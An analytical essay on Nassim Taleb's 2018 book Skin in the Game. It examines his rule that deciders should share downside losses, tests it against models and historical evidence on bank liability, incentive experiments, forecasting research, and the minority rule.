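# Nassim Taleb's Skin in the Game (2018) and its main arguments

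## The book and its rule that deciders should share the downside

*Skin in the Game: Hidden Asymmetries in Daily Life* is a 2018 book by Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a Lebanese-American essayist who traded options before he wrote about probability. Its central rule is that anyone who makes a decision or gives advice should bear a real share of the loss if things turn out badly. Taleb treats this as both an ethical rule and a way to manage risk, and he applies it to bankers, doctors, politicians, economists, Roman emperors and book reviewers.

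According to his publisher, Penguin Random House, Taleb spent twenty-one years as a risk taker before he turned to research. *Skin in the Game* is the fifth volume of the *Incerto*, his series on uncertainty, after *Fooled by Randomness* (2001), *The Black Swan* (2007), *The Bed of Procrustes* (2010) and *Antifragile* (2012). The rule began in *Antifragile*, where Taleb complained of a "malignant transfer of fragility" (quoted in Truthdig's *Having 'Skin in the Game'*), in which one party gets the benefits and another, often without knowing it, gets the harm. He then developed the rule with the philosopher Constantine Sandis in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (2013), which states it formally and defends it philosophically. The *Review of Behavioral Economics* published the paper in 2014. The 2018 book is looser than the paper. Taleb had already posted many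 of its chapters online as essays, according to City Journal's review.

Eliason's *Skin in the Game by Nassim Nicholas Taleb* quotes Taleb's description of the book as four topics in one: the reliability of knowledge, fairness between people, the sharing of information in transactions, and rationality in complex systems. Taleb thinks the four are inseparable. Someone who bears the consequences of his own mistakes finds out what he really knows, cannot shift his losses onto others, has less reason to hide defects, and has to stay solvent and alive. This last requirement leads to the book's discussion of ruin, a loss so severe that a person cannot continue.

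### Agency problems and fat tails

An agency problem arises when one person acts for another and their interests differ. For example, a fund manager who keeps a fifth of his clients' profits but bears none of their losses benefits from gambles that his clients would refuse. Economists have studied agency problems for decades, but Taleb and Sandis think they neglected tail risk, the risk of a rare and very large loss, which is also the easiest kind to hide.

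Large losses matter more in some domains than in others. In *The importance of Taleb's system*, the economist Branko Milanovic explains the difference by comparing a lift with a flood dyke. An engineer who designs a lift for eight people can allow 250 pounds for each, add 1,000 pounds for safety, and feel confident in a lift that holds 3,000. The builder of a dyke can't be as confident in a safety margin, because the next great flood might be five or ten times worse than any on record. Floods are fat-tailed, meaning that a few extreme events dominate the total or the average. Taleb and Sandis write that in a long fat-tailed series, the single most extreme observation is of the same order as the sum of all of them. They count economic variables as extremely fat-tailed.

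A good record therefore proves little, because in most years a trader with a one-in-fifty annual chance of collapse looks just like a trader with none. The client can't see the danger from past results, and often the trader can't either, but he does know which disasters won't hurt him.

### What the rule requires

Taleb and Sandis hold that anyone involved in an action that might harm others should be "required to be exposed to some damage, regardless of context". Taleb extends this to opinions. In a passage that Athenarium's *Incentives and symmetry* quotes, he writes that anyone whose advice others follow is morally obliged to face its consequences, so an economist should disclose his portfolio and keep his views on the market to himself.

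Taleb gives different answers about how much of the damage a decider should bear. In the paper, the standard is "some". In a Stanford talk transcribed by STVP (2024), he said that a manager who loses clients' money should face "the same risk" as they do. Eaton (2018), in *I hope for Goldman Sachs' bankruptcy*, reports a milder standard, "a share of the harm". The difference matters because a manager with 1 percent of his wealth in his own fund meets the standard of "some" but not that of "the same risk".

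Taleb insists that skin in the game must include a penalty, and he rejects the common use of the phrase for any incentive, such as a bonus for hard work. Suppose a bank earns 10 a year for nine years and loses 150 in the tenth, and an executive takes a tenth of each year's profit. He ends up with 9, while everyone else is 69 worse off. If he also owed a tenth of the loss, he would pay back 15 and finish 6 down. Sharing the loss would therefore give him a reason to avoid a strategy that the bonus alone encourages.

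Penalties can also work by removing people they fail to deter. In the prologue to *Skin in the Game* (Penguin, 2019), Taleb writes that skin in the game is "more filter than deterrence". Bad pilots die in their own crashes and stop killing passengers, whether or not anyone learns a lesson. Taleb and Sandis likewise argue that fear of loss restrains crooks fairly soon, while fools, who do not see the risk they run, carry on until their own losses remove them.

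The two authors call the rule necessary but "perhaps not sufficient", and they illustrate why in a footnote. It cites research by the economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate on overconfident chief executives, who put too much of their own money into their companies and take more risk as a result. Their skin in the game makes them more dangerous to their shareholders until the filter removes them.

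### Hammurabi's builder and the Bob Rubin trade

The oldest example of this rule is in Hammurabi's code, from about 3,800 years ago, under which a builder was put to death if a house he built collapsed and killed its owner. Taleb and Sandis call this the best risk-management rule ever. A builder always knows more about a house than his client or an inspector does, and the foundations are where he can most easily save money without being noticed. This puts an inspector at a disadvantage, whereas the death penalty makes the builder responsible for safety, and he is the one person who knows where the weak points are.

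Taleb and Sandis cite the Babylonian Talmud, whose rabbis argued that "an eye for an eye" must be figurative because a literal reading would let a blind man put out other people's eyes with impunity. The penalty therefore has to take a different form from the injury, usually money. This lets the rule work in an economy of specialists, where a supplier can seldom suffer the same harm as his customer but can always suffer a penalty large enough to deter him.

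Another of Hammurabi's clauses fits Taleb's rule less well. If a house collapsed and killed the owner's firstborn son, the builder's firstborn son had to die. In a talk on *Skin in the Game* at Google, Taleb described this as a search for symmetry and said the point of the code was to own the risks you create for others. But the clause balances the harm between two families by killing a son who created no risk and decided nothing, which is close to what Taleb objects to elsewhere.

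His modern villain is Robert Rubin, a former US Treasury Secretary who collected more than $120 million from Citibank in the decade before the banking crash of 2008. Taleb writes that when taxpayers rescued the bank, Rubin returned nothing and pleaded uncertainty: "Heads he wins, tails he shouts 'Black Swan.'" A Bob Rubin trade is any position that earns steady income from a risk that rarely shows, then leaves somebody else to pay when it blows up. Taleb's list of those who paid includes Spanish grammar specialists and supervisors in tin can factories. The argument holds whether or not Rubin foresaw the danger, because the arrangement either paid him to ignore it or let him go on not seeing it. Taleb puts much of the blame on governments, since without bailouts more of the losses would have fallen on the people who ran the risks.

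### The ethical argument

Put in order, the moral case runs like this:

1. Nearly every decision has uncertain results, and the person who decides answers for what he ought to have known as well as for what he knew.
2. We should not treat others as we would not want them to treat us. This is the silver rule.
3. Nobody wants to carry a stranger's losses while the stranger keeps the gains.
4. So someone who sets things up that way wrongs the people who carry the losses, whatever he intended.
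5. Bearing part of the loss restores the symmetry, so he must bear part of it.

The second premise is a deliberate departure from the golden rule, which tells us to treat others as we would like them to treat us. Taleb finds that rule intrusive. He told the Google audience that he likes raw Lebanese meat but has no business forcing it on anyone. His main reason, quoted in Kling's *Playing the Game of Life to Avoid Losing*, is that we know what is bad with much more clarity than what is good.

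The last step of the argument, that the decider must be hurt himself, is the weakest, because symmetry could be restored in other ways. He could ask for the consent of the people he puts at risk, or compensate victims in full through an insurer and hardly feel the loss. Fairness alone therefore does not show why he has to be hurt. Taleb also needs the argument that harm filters out bad deciders, since an incompetent builder with insurance can keep building houses.

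Taleb and Sandis offer the rule as a constraint on every kind of moral theory. They say we should be suspicious of anyone who uses any belief about duty or the general good to justify keeping the gains from a risk and passing the losses to others. They sort conduct into three groups.

| | No skin in the game | Skin in the game | Skin in someone else's game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes the loss | Other people | The person who decides | The person who decides, for the sake of others |
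| Moral character | Egoistic | Neither egoistic nor altruistic | Altruistic |
| Their examples | Bankers, bureaucrats, consultants, economists | Artisans, entrepreneurs, traders | Saints, knights, some maverick scientists |

Most people spend most of their time in the middle column. The job titles are the least reliable part of the scheme, because Taleb and Sandis also count a damaged reputation as skin in the game when it costs future earnings, as it can for a surgeon whose malpractice everyone can see. By that definition, a consultant with a few watchful clients may belong in the middle column, and a trader at a bank too big to fail belongs in the left column.

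Taleb's demand for symmetry also covers information. In the first chapter (reprinted on Barnes & Noble's page for *Skin in the Game*), he retells Cicero's puzzle about a merchant who brings corn from Alexandria to Rhodes during a famine and must decide whether to tell buyers that many more ships are on their way. The Stoic Diogenes of Babylon thought the merchant need disclose only what the law requires, while his student Antipater thought he must disclose everything. Taleb sides with Antipater, but admits that his fellow traders followed this rule only among themselves and felt free to unload unwanted stock on distant strangers they called "the Swiss".

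The first premise, about answering for what one ought to have known, raises the old problem of moral luck, which is whether chance can make one person guiltier than another. Two drivers may be equally reckless, though only one kills a pedestrian. According to Taleb and Sandis, the philosopher Bernard Williams held the unlucky driver guilty of something worse, while followers of Kant would charge both only with reckless driving. Taleb and Sandis agree with the Kantians that the drivers are equally guilty, but they consider a certain kind of reckless driving morally as bad as manslaughter. Acting exposes people to bad luck, they argue, so foreseeable bad luck is no excuse. A small probability of harm is no excuse either, because the risk grows with repetition. If each act carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of tragedy, a thousand such acts carry about a 63 percent chance of at least one.

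This reasoning is hard to reconcile with Hammurabi's code. It implies that a builder who skimps on foundations and gets away with it is as guilty as one whose house falls down, yet only the second is put to death under the code. Taleb and Sandis could reply that both builders faced the same threat when they started work, and that the rule requires equal exposure beforehand. That is a fair defence of the rule as a way of managing risk, but as an account of who deserves punishment, the rule still depends heavily on luck.

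### Hard cases

Taleb and Sandis want cooks to taste their own food and helicopter mechanics to take random flights on the machines they repair. But a barber cannot cut his own hair, and the maker of a cancer drug should not take it while healthy, so they amend the rule to say that people should use their products *conditionally*, when the occasion arises. This requires very little of the barber and the chemist. Most drug makers will never have the cancer in question, so in practice only lawsuits or lost reputation can deter them.

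A judge cannot serve part of each sentence he hands down. Taleb's answer is a story from Herodotus, which Christopher Silvester retells in his review. King Cambyses had a corrupt judge flayed, and the judge's son then had to give rulings from a chair upholstered with the skin. This penalty is for corruption, so it doesn't apply to an honest judge who convicts an innocent man. If the law punished honest mistakes too, judges might only learn to avoid hard cases.

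Doctors have skin in the game, but it is misplaced. A doctor may be sued if a patient dies weeks after leaving without a prescription, while the side effects of an unnecessary drug appear years later and are not traced back to anyone. Taleb also writes that hospitals measure cancer survival at five years, which favours radiation over laser surgery even where radiation causes second tumours and leaves fewer patients alive at twenty. He concedes that nobody can directly make medicine less asymmetric, and instead advises patients to avoid treatment for mild complaints and save medicine for severe ones. That may be sensible, but it gives up on making the adviser share the risk.

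Perezgonzalez (2018), in *Book Review*, points out that Taleb exempts from his rule harmless opinions that nobody is about to act on, and that this exemption could also cover much of the science Taleb attacks.

### From the rule to policy

Taleb and Sandis start with managers' pay. By their figures, investors in the US stock market lost up to $2 trillion between 2000 and 2010 compared with holding cash or Treasury bills, while corporate managers received more than $400 billion. A manager who loses money keeps earlier bonuses and does not incur a negative one. Taleb and Sandis propose making managers "eat some of the losses".

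For war, they borrow a proposal from the consumer advocate Ralph Nader that legislators who vote for a war should submit themselves or their own kin to the draft. Taleb defends conscription on the same ground. He adds that fewer than a third of Roman emperors died in their beds, and that Julian the Apostate died in battle against the Persians with a spear in his chest. This is poor evidence that personal risk makes rulers peaceful. Taleb himself describes Julian as fighting in a "never-ending war" on that frontier, and the deaths of emperors did not end it.

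Where nobody can impose a penalty, Taleb and Sandis would make units of government smaller. They argue that a town councillor meets the people he has harmed and feels ashamed, whereas "spreadsheets do not make people feel shame". Smaller units also lead to smaller errors. Kling reads all this as a case for libertarianism. Taleb and Sandis, however, do not object to states looking after their citizens' welfare, only to their doing it through a central government where officials can hide behind anonymity.

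They also want the rule to work without the state. A regulation needs an enforcer, but two people can agree on a heuristic, or rule of thumb, between themselves. For example, one might buy the other's goods if the seller uses them too, or listen to a forecast if the forecaster loses money when it is wrong. In the book, Taleb defends tort law because it lets injured customers sue, which makes the seller share some of the downside again, though he expects people to abuse it.

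The bargain suits buyers and sellers. It does much less for the taxpayers in the Rubin story or for civilians in a country that someone else has decided to invade, because they had no chance to refuse. Those are the cases that anger Taleb, and fixing any of them requires someone to change a law, end a bailout or break up an institution.

### The first reviews

Zoe Williams, reviewing the book in the *Guardian* in February 2018, found Taleb's writing charismatic but thought that each idea "fails in the particular", however workable it sounds in the abstract. In *Reviewing the Reviewers*, Taleb accused Williams, John Gapper of the *Financial Times* and Philip Coggan of *The Economist* of poor reading comprehension. He argued that reviewers used to be unaccountable but now have skin in the game too, because authors can expose them in public. He added that his comments had deterred other reviewers.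 But the threat of public scorn may deter careful critics as easily as careless ones, and it doesn't answer Williams's criticism. She is partly right, since Taleb has to change his demand for the barber, the judge and the doctor, and drops it for the doctor. But bankers' pay is also a particular case, and the rule gives a definite instruction there that someone could follow.

Milanovic was much warmer. He ranked Taleb among the most important thinkers of the day for having built a complete system, from the statistics of rare events through a theory of knowledge to an ethics. But he did not share Taleb's conservatism about old institutions, and he called the demand that people live by what they preach controversial, since it could mean rejecting Rousseau's views on raising children because he abandoned his own. Milanovic still thought the demand defensible, because a belief is more convincing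 when the person who holds it lives by it. However, raising his own children would have made Rousseau more convincing without changing the quality of his advice.

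## Hidden losses, penalties and the trust owed to experts

Taleb's criticism of bankers depends on the claim that someone who shares in gains but not in losses does best by choosing a Bob Rubin trade. Taleb and Sandis support this with a small mathematical model in which an agent manages a client's money over many periods. In a good period he takes a share *g* of the gain. In a bad period he pays nothing, but the client dismisses him and his income stops.

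His expected pay depends on how much a good period brings him and how many good periods he gets before the first loss. If the average gain in a good period is *E*, he collects *g* × *E* each time. If every period has the same probability *F* of being good, he has a chance *F* of collecting at least once, *F*² of collecting at least twice, and so on. The sum *F* + *F*² + *F*³ + … comes to *F*/(1 − *F*), so:

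expected pay ≈ *g* × *E* × *F*/(1 − *F*)

This formula does not include the size of the client's loss. Suppose the agent takes 20 percent of gains and can choose between two strategies.

| | Strategy A | Strategy B |
|---|---|---|
| Good period | Gain of 10, probability 0.6 | Gain of 2, probability 0.99 |
| Bad period | Loss of 5, probability 0.4 | Loss of 300, probability 0.01 |
| Client's average result per period, before fees | +4 | −1.02 |
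| Good periods expected before the first loss | 1.5 | 99 |
| Agent's expected pay | 3 | 39.6 |

The agent earns thirteen times as much from strategy B, which harms his client, as from strategy A. Between the agent's hiring and dismissal, the client gains an average of 10 under A and loses an average of 102 under B, before fees. If the rare loss were 3,000 instead of 300, the agent would still expect to earn 39.6.

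Over ten periods, B has about a 90 percent chance of showing no loss, while A has less than a 1 percent chance. Fat tails make a good record even more misleading. Taleb and Sandis calculate that if losses follow the "eighty-twenty" pattern, more than 90 percent of results are better than the true average.

The figure of 39.6 assumes that the agent stays through ninety-nine good years, which is longer than anyone's career. If he retires after twenty years, his expected pay from B falls to 7.2, still more than double what he gets from A.

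Clients also tend to give more money to managers with clean records. If the fund grows by 10 percent after each good year, the agent earns 3.5 instead of 3 over twenty years of A, and 20 instead of 7.2 over twenty years of B. A loss after nineteen good years is also larger, at about 1,800 instead of 300. Taleb and Sandis give the example of IndyMac, an American mortgage lender whose risks kept growing until it failed in the subprime crisis. Their own table shows pay rising more steeply with growth, but their formula exaggerates the effect because it applies the fund's final size to every earlier good period.

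Now suppose the agent must also pay 20 percent of the loss. He expects 2 from A and −20.4 from B, so he picks A. If he pays only 5 percent, he expects 2.75 from A and 24.6 from B, so he still picks B. In this example, he switches to A only when his share passes about 12 percent. That is a problem for the version of Taleb's rule that requires "some" damage, since a small share of the loss can satisfy the rule without changing the agent's choice.

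### Deterrence and the filter

A penalty deters only people who see the risk they are running, expect to pay for it and have enough money to do so. The agent who owes 20 percent of a loss of 300 must pay 60, but if the disaster comes early he will have earned almost nothing to pay it with. Taleb and Sandis concede that penalties may also fail to restrain overconfident chief executives, so in those cases the rule has to rely on the filter.

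The filter works even if nobody understands the risk, but only if the loss falls on the person who took it, is large enough to put him out of business, and arrives before he retires. It fails if someone bails him out or hires him again. Bad drivers meet these conditions fairly often because they take the same risk every day. A trader who follows strategy B waits a hundred years on average for his disaster, so he will probably retire rich. Even when the filter removes him, it protects only the clients he would have had next, because his current client has already lost the money.

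In the model, dismissing managers at their first loss tends to filter out the safer one first. The manager who follows A lasts two and a half periods on average and the manager who follows B lasts a hundred, so the client keeps the dangerous manager forty times as long. If both managers had most of their own savings in the fund, A's small losses would hurt its manager and B's large loss would ruin its manager. Taleb's filter has to respond to the size of losses, but most clients and employers respond to how often they happen.

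### Bankers who stood to lose their own money

It is hard to test whether liability makes bankers careful, because careful people may choose careful banks. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, avoided this problem by using the dates when bankers married. In New England between 1867 and 1880, bankers who married after new marital property laws took effect had limited liability, because creditors could no longer take a wife's property to pay her husband's debts. Bankers who had married earlier remained fully exposed, so two bankers in similar jobs could have quite different amounts to lose depending on when they married.

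The results support Taleb's argument. Bankers who married after the law passed had less liability, and their banks borrowed more, were slower to admit losses and made more risky and fraudulent loans than those run by bankers who had married earlier. Their banks also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were strongest for the bankers whose liability had fallen most, as one would expect if liability was the cause.

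Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues (2021), in *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*, tested the idea on a larger scale, with about 4,200 American banks in the Great Depression. Most states then had double liability, which meant that if a bank failed, the holder of a share with a face value of $100 could lose the share and owe up to $100 more. Six of the states in the sample had ordinary limited liability. They compared banks in those six states with banks of similar size in neighbouring double-liability states, within the same Federal Reserve district. The rate of distress, which included closures, takeovers and emergency capital raising, was 29 percent higher under limited liability.

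This is good evidence for deterrence in particular. Shareholders paid the extra money only after a bank had failed, so the money could not have prevented the failure. But the prospect of paying could have made owners more careful beforehand, and bank managers in this period usually owned a lot of shares. It could also have reassured depositors and so prevented runs, which would have helped the banks even if no one took less risk.

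Earlier studies of shareholder liability have conflicting results, as Aldunate and colleagues acknowledge. In one, limited-liability banks failed more often in normal times but less often in crises, including in 1930. In another, liability had no significant relation to bank closures from 1929 to 1933. One plausible reason why liability might not help is that depositors may stop watching a bank if they know its shareholders will have to pay.

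Studies of managers give clearer results. Anderson, Choi and Rhee found that in the Panic of 1893, banks whose presidents had more personal liability took fewer risks and were less likely to suffer runs or fail. *Choosing To Fail* (Anderson, Calomiris and Rhee, 2026) examines California after the same panic, where the owners of state banks had unlimited liability. It found that bank presidents with more to lose were more likely to close their banks voluntarily and in good order, before a collapse. In Taleb's terms, they left before they were filtered out, which is better for depositors. But unlimited liability also made lending shrink more in downturns, when a banker who might lose his house has good reason to refuse a loan even to a sound business.

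The evidence from 2008 looks much worse for Taleb. In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010) studied 95 American banks and financial firms. At the end of 2006, the median chief executive held shares and options in his own bank worth more than eight times his total pay for that year. Banks whose chiefs had more to lose did worse in the crisis, the opposite of what should happen if a large personal stake makes people careful. An increase of one standard deviation in the chief executive's financial stake went with stock returns 9.6 percentage points lower in 2007 and 2008. The chiefs kept their shares into the crash and lost a great deal of money.

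We can't tell from a correlation in a single crisis whether the shareholdings caused the losses. Perhaps overconfident chief executives both held more shares and made worse loans. But the finding does rule out a simple version of Taleb's rule, in which any large personal stake is enough. It also complicates his story about Robert Rubin, since many bank chief executives lost heavily along with everyone else. Taleb and Sandis could reply that chief executives still have more to gain than to lose, because they keep the pay they collected in good years.

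A better reply is that bank shares are the wrong kind of stake. Becht, Bolton and Roell (2026), in *Bank Governance*, give the example of a bank with assets of $30 and debts of $30, so its shares are worth nothing. The bank can spend $10 on a project with a 10 percent chance of returning $80 and a 90 percent chance of returning nothing. If the project succeeds, the shareholders get $70 after the creditors are paid. If it fails, the shareholders lose nothing and the creditors are $10 short. On average, the shareholders gain $7 and the creditors lose $9. An executive with all his savings in the shares therefore has a financial reason to go ahead, even though the project loses $2 on average.

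Becht and colleagues think reformers after 2008 made this mistake by tying bankers' pay more closely to shareholders' interests. Credit Suisse had deferred pay, clawbacks that let it recover past bonuses, and more capital than regulators required, yet it still collapsed in 2023. One bank's failure can't prove that such reforms increase risk, but deferring a banker's shares for five years doesn't change who pays when the bank fails. Becht and colleagues would rather tie pay to creditors' interests, which is closer to double liability, and to what Taleb's argument requires, than a large shareholding is.

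The hidden-loss model also leaves out regulators. *How Removing Limits on Bankers' Incentive Pay Affects Bank Risk and Value* (De Angelis, Doshi and colleagues, 2025) reports that where banking regulation is strict, pay that rewards gains more steeply may have no significant effect on a bank's tail risk. It can still encourage managers to take more systematic risk, which moves with the whole market. So bankers may respond to such pay by taking whichever risks the rules still allow.

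### The Intellectual Yet Idiot

Bankers' mistakes eventually show up as financial losses, but Taleb thinks many academics and officials never face even that test. He calls such a person an Intellectual Yet Idiot (IYI), someone with good credentials who tells other people what to do and doesn't bear the results.

Taleb's argument is about who judges an expert's work. A plumber whose pipes leak will lose customers, whatever other plumbers think of him, but an academic economist depends on other economists, who referee his papers and decide whether to promote him. If they all share a mistake, nothing outside the profession forces them to give it up. Taleb and Sandis say that economists' work is fine "so long as they please the journal editors", and propose to stop economists from teaching practitioners.

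This is a reasonable worry about some fields, but the lack of a personal penalty can't be the whole explanation. Physicists also depend on their peers and lose no money when a theory fails, yet they drop theories that experiments contradict because they agree on what would count as failure. People can also learn the wrong lesson from exposure to reality. A trader who follows strategy B with his own money may see decades of good results and wrongly conclude that he is skilled.

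Ignoring experts can also do harm. Becht and colleagues cite a study of Germany's state-owned regional banks, whose boards included political appointees with little financial knowledge. In 2007 and 2008 these banks lost three times as much as private ones. But in the United States, banks with more financial experts among their independent directors had taken more risk before the crisis. The German boards seem not to have understood the risks, while the American directors may have understood them and approved them because shareholders stood to gain.

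The IYI label can easily become circular. If Taleb applies it only to experts who turned out to be wrong, then IYIs are wrong by definition. Some of his signs of an IYI, such as not lifting heavy weights, are just matters of taste. Using the label fairly would require sorting people before knowing who was right, based on whether their income or standing falls when their advice fails. One could then test the claim that people without this exposure give worse advice. The sorting would be awkward, because Taleb and Sandis count a lost reputation as skin in the game, and some academics have a good deal of reputation to lose.

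### Do higher stakes make people more accurate?

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, in *Cognitive Biases*, tested whether people reason better when more money depends on it. They gave 1,236 university students in Nairobi problems that people usually get wrong. In one, students had to estimate the chance that a woman with a positive scan has breast cancer. They were told that 1 percent of women have it, and that the scan detects 80 percent of cancers but gives a false alarm for 9.6 percent of healthy women. Most students guessed far higher than the correct answer, which is about 8 percent because healthy women are so much more numerous that most positive scans are false alarms.

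Every student first answered questions on one type of problem with no bonus. For a second type, the researchers randomly offered either a standard bonus of about $1.30 or a very large one of about $130, more than a typical participant's monthly income. Students who could win the large bonus spent about 40 percent longer on each question, so they were clearly trying. But in five of the six tasks, their error rate was statistically indistinguishable from that of students with the standard bonus. With the large bonus, between 40 and 90 percent of answers were still wrong, depending on the task. The large bonus clearly reduced errors only on trick questions where the first answer that comes to mind is wrong and a little more thought helps.

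Enke and colleagues had also asked 68 economists and Harvard students to predict the results. On average, they expected performance to improve by 25 percent with the standard bonus and by another 25 percent with the large one. They were wrong because, like Taleb, they were confident that high stakes improve performance.

The experiment bears on only part of his argument. The students could win money but not lose it, and fear of loss might affect their concentration differently. They also answered too few questions for bad reasoners to be filtered out over time. The results still undermine the idea that people make these mistakes because they have no reason to try.

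The work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock is harder for Taleb to explain. Tetlock became known for showing how badly political experts forecast. From 2011 he helped lead a team in a tournament run by the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, in which volunteers estimated the chances of political and economic events by set dates. His team comfortably beat its university rivals, and its best forecasters stayed accurate from one year to the next. The volunteers had little money at stake, but they received a score once each answer was known, and that seems to have been enough to show who was good and to help people improve.

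Taleb replies that being right on yes-or-no questions is different from surviving real payoffs. Tetlock accepts the distinction and wrote a paper about it with Taleb in 2013. Someone who takes the other side of strategy B, paying 2 in every good year and collecting 300 in the bad one, loses money in 99 years out of 100 but makes 1.02 a year on average. A pundit who announces every January that there will be no disaster is right 99 percent of the time, but anyone who follows him into strategy B will lose money. Taleb and Sandis add that people with skin in the game don't mind being wrong most of the time if their wins are large enough.

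This is a good argument against judging a pundit by how often he is right, but a weaker one against Tetlock's forecasters, who give probabilities. A forecaster who puts the chance of disaster at 1 percent is exactly right, and the investor then needs only an estimate of its size. The forecaster can supply that too, by giving the chance that the loss will exceed 100, then 200, then 300. But nobody can score forecasts of once-in-a-century losses within a lifetime, so Tetlock's method can't distinguish good forecasters from bad ones for the events Taleb cares about most. Survival can't distinguish good traders from bad ones either, because someone who follows strategy B for twenty years has an 82 percent chance of never meeting the disaster.

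*The Economist*'s review of the book accused Taleb of holding his own arguments to different standards, and his paper with Sandis gives some support to the accusation. Taleb and Sandis write that predictions about society and the economy "don't work", yet they call the financial crisis "predictable". The two statements are compatible if Taleb and Sandis mean only that fragile banks eventually fail. But a forecast with no date is very hard to prove wrong, and Taleb would not accept one from an economist.

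They also ridicule a much-cited 1999 paper, "Coherent Measures of Risk", as an example of academic rigour without consequences, and link it to value at risk, a standard estimate of the loss a bank should exceed on only, say, one day in a hundred. But the paper is known for criticising value at risk, partly for the same reason Taleb does, which is that the measure ignores how large the loss is on that one day.

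## The minority rule: how a few inflexible people set the choices of all

In a chapter called "The Most Intolerant Wins", Taleb argues that a small group can decide for everyone else if its members won't compromise and nobody else minds much. He calls this the minority rule, and thinks three or four percent of a population can be enough. The group needs no authority, unlike the bankers and officials in his other examples, whose jobs let them decide for other people.

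Taleb's favourite example is soft drinks. Laurence Siegel writes in Advisor Perspectives' *Why Nassim Taleb Thinks Leaders Make Poor Decisions* that observant Jews are a fraction of a percent of the population, yet almost all soft drinks are kosher. Making a drink kosher is fairly easy, while selling two versions means labelling, storing and shipping them separately. Halal catering works the same way. Taleb is quoted in The Economist's *Nassim Taleb explains the power of "skin in the game"* (2018) as observing that a kosher or halal eater will never eat other food, but other people are free to eat kosher or halal.

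The argument depends on three conditions. One side must refuse an option that the other side accepts but doesn't prefer. The option that both accept must cost little more than the one refused. And the refusers must live among everyone else, so that most shops and hosts have to deal with them.

### The household model

Taleb uses renormalization, a method from physics, to explain how one person's refusal to eat something can spread through a whole market. The method replaces a block of small units with one larger unit, then repeats the step. He credits the French physicist Serge Galam with applying it to opinions. In his example, a daughter in a family of four refuses genetically modified food. Her family finds it simpler to stop buying it, and friends who invite the family to a barbecue stop serving it. In the Penguin edition, the local grocer then switches too, which affects the wholesaler.

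If a share *p* of people refuse, a random household of four has no refuser with probability (1 − *p*)⁴, so the share of households that refuse is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴. The same formula applies again when four households form a larger group.

| People in each group | Groups that refuse, if 3% of people refuse and live at random | Groups that refuse, if the same 3% share households |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11% | 3% |
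| 16 | 39% | 11% |
| 64 | 86% | 39% |
| 256 | 99.96% | 86% |

A group of 256 refuses unless every member is flexible, and a random group of that size contains about eight refusers. This arithmetic doesn't make three or four percent special. If only one person in 10,000 refused, more than 99 percent of groups would still refuse after eight steps, when each group has about 65,000 people. Kosher drinkers are also well below three percent. Taleb's figure is at best a rough guess at how large a minority must be before sellers find it worthwhile to accommodate it.

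### When the conditions fail

The right-hand column shows what happens if refusers live together. They fill 3 percent of households, so the first step changes nothing. But if their households are scattered among the others, this delays the process by only one step. To stop it, refusers would have to cluster at every level, with their own streets, towns and shops. Taleb accepts this, and says a minority in a ghetto with its own economy would not impose its choices on others. *Stronger together* (2024), a mathematical study of networks, reports a related result, that a minority smaller than 25 percent cannot both keep mostly to itself and have many connections.

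A caterer's options illustrate the cost condition. Suppose he has 100 guests, three of whom eat only halal, and earns 5 on each ordinary meal. He can lose the three guests, make every meal halal, or pay for a second kitchen line and cook both kinds.

| Extra cost of a halal meal | Cost of a second line | Loss if he ignores the three | Cost of all halal | Cost of both | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
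| 0.10 | 50 | 15 | 10 | 50.30 | All halal |
| 0.10 | 5 | 15 | 10 | 5.30 | Both |
| 1.00 | 50 | 15 | 100 | 53 | Ordinary food only |

Taleb's result appears only in the top row. In the bottom row, the minority gets nothing unless each halal guest would take three friends elsewhere. In that case, ignoring the minority would cost 60, so the caterer would cook both halal and non-halal food.

Large markets can also weaken the minority's influence. With 1,000 guests and the costs in the top row, making everything halal costs 100 while cooking both costs 53, so the caterer cooks both. This fits poorly with a model in which the minority gets stronger as groups get larger, because a big wholesaler can often stock two products more easily than a small shop can. The problem doesn't arise with soft drinks because the extra cost per bottle is close to zero.

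The household model also assumes that every mixed group gives way. If only one in five did, the share of refusing groups would fall from 3 percent to 2.3 percent after one step and 1.8 percent after two. With groups of four, a small minority grows only if more than about a quarter of mixed groups give way.

### Persuasion needs more people than a veto

Small minorities have much less power in Galam's own models. In *Democratic Thwarting of Majority Rule in opinion dynamics* (Galam, 2025), people meet in small groups, adopt the local majority's opinion and then regroup at random. In groups of four, a shared prejudice settles ties, and if it always favors one side, that side eventually wins from any starting share above about 23 percent. A minority of 3 percent would shrink to about 0.5 percent after one round, because it needs two supporters in a group rather than one. Without the prejudice,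 the tipping point is 50 percent, a result restated in *Ratio-Dependent Contrarian Activation in Opinion Dynamics* (2026).

Inflexibility helps a minority, but 3 percent is still too few to win on its own. Galam and Jacobs (2007), in *The role of inflexible minorities in the breaking of democratic opinion dynamics*, extended the model to include people who never change their minds. In groups of three, these people guarantee that their side wins once they exceed about 17 percent of the population. By the same equations, an inflexible 3 percent wins only if flexible supporters bring its side's starting share above about 48 percent. Otherwise, its side's support settles at about 3.1 percent.

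If both sides have equally many inflexible members, the tipping point returns to 50 percent. A halal caterer can also face inflexible guests on both sides, because the Sikh code of conduct forbids ritually slaughtered meat. No single meat dish would suit both observant Muslims and observant Sikhs.

The gap between 3 percent and 17 or 23 percent comes from how the flexible people behave. In Galam's models someone has to persuade them, which takes a local majority or at least a tie. In Taleb's version they keep their opinions and eat what the refuser eats.

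### Experiments on committed minorities

The best-known experiment in this area also involved a kind of persuasion. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, randomly paired players each typed a name for a pictured face. They gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't (*Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, 2018). Once a group had settled on a name, players working for the researchers began to insist on a different one.

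In five groups, these committed players made up 21 percent or less, and on average only 6 percent of the other players were using the new name by the end. In the other five groups, they made up between 25 and 31 percent, and most of the other players switched. In one pair of groups, the one that succeeded had just one more committed player than the one that failed.

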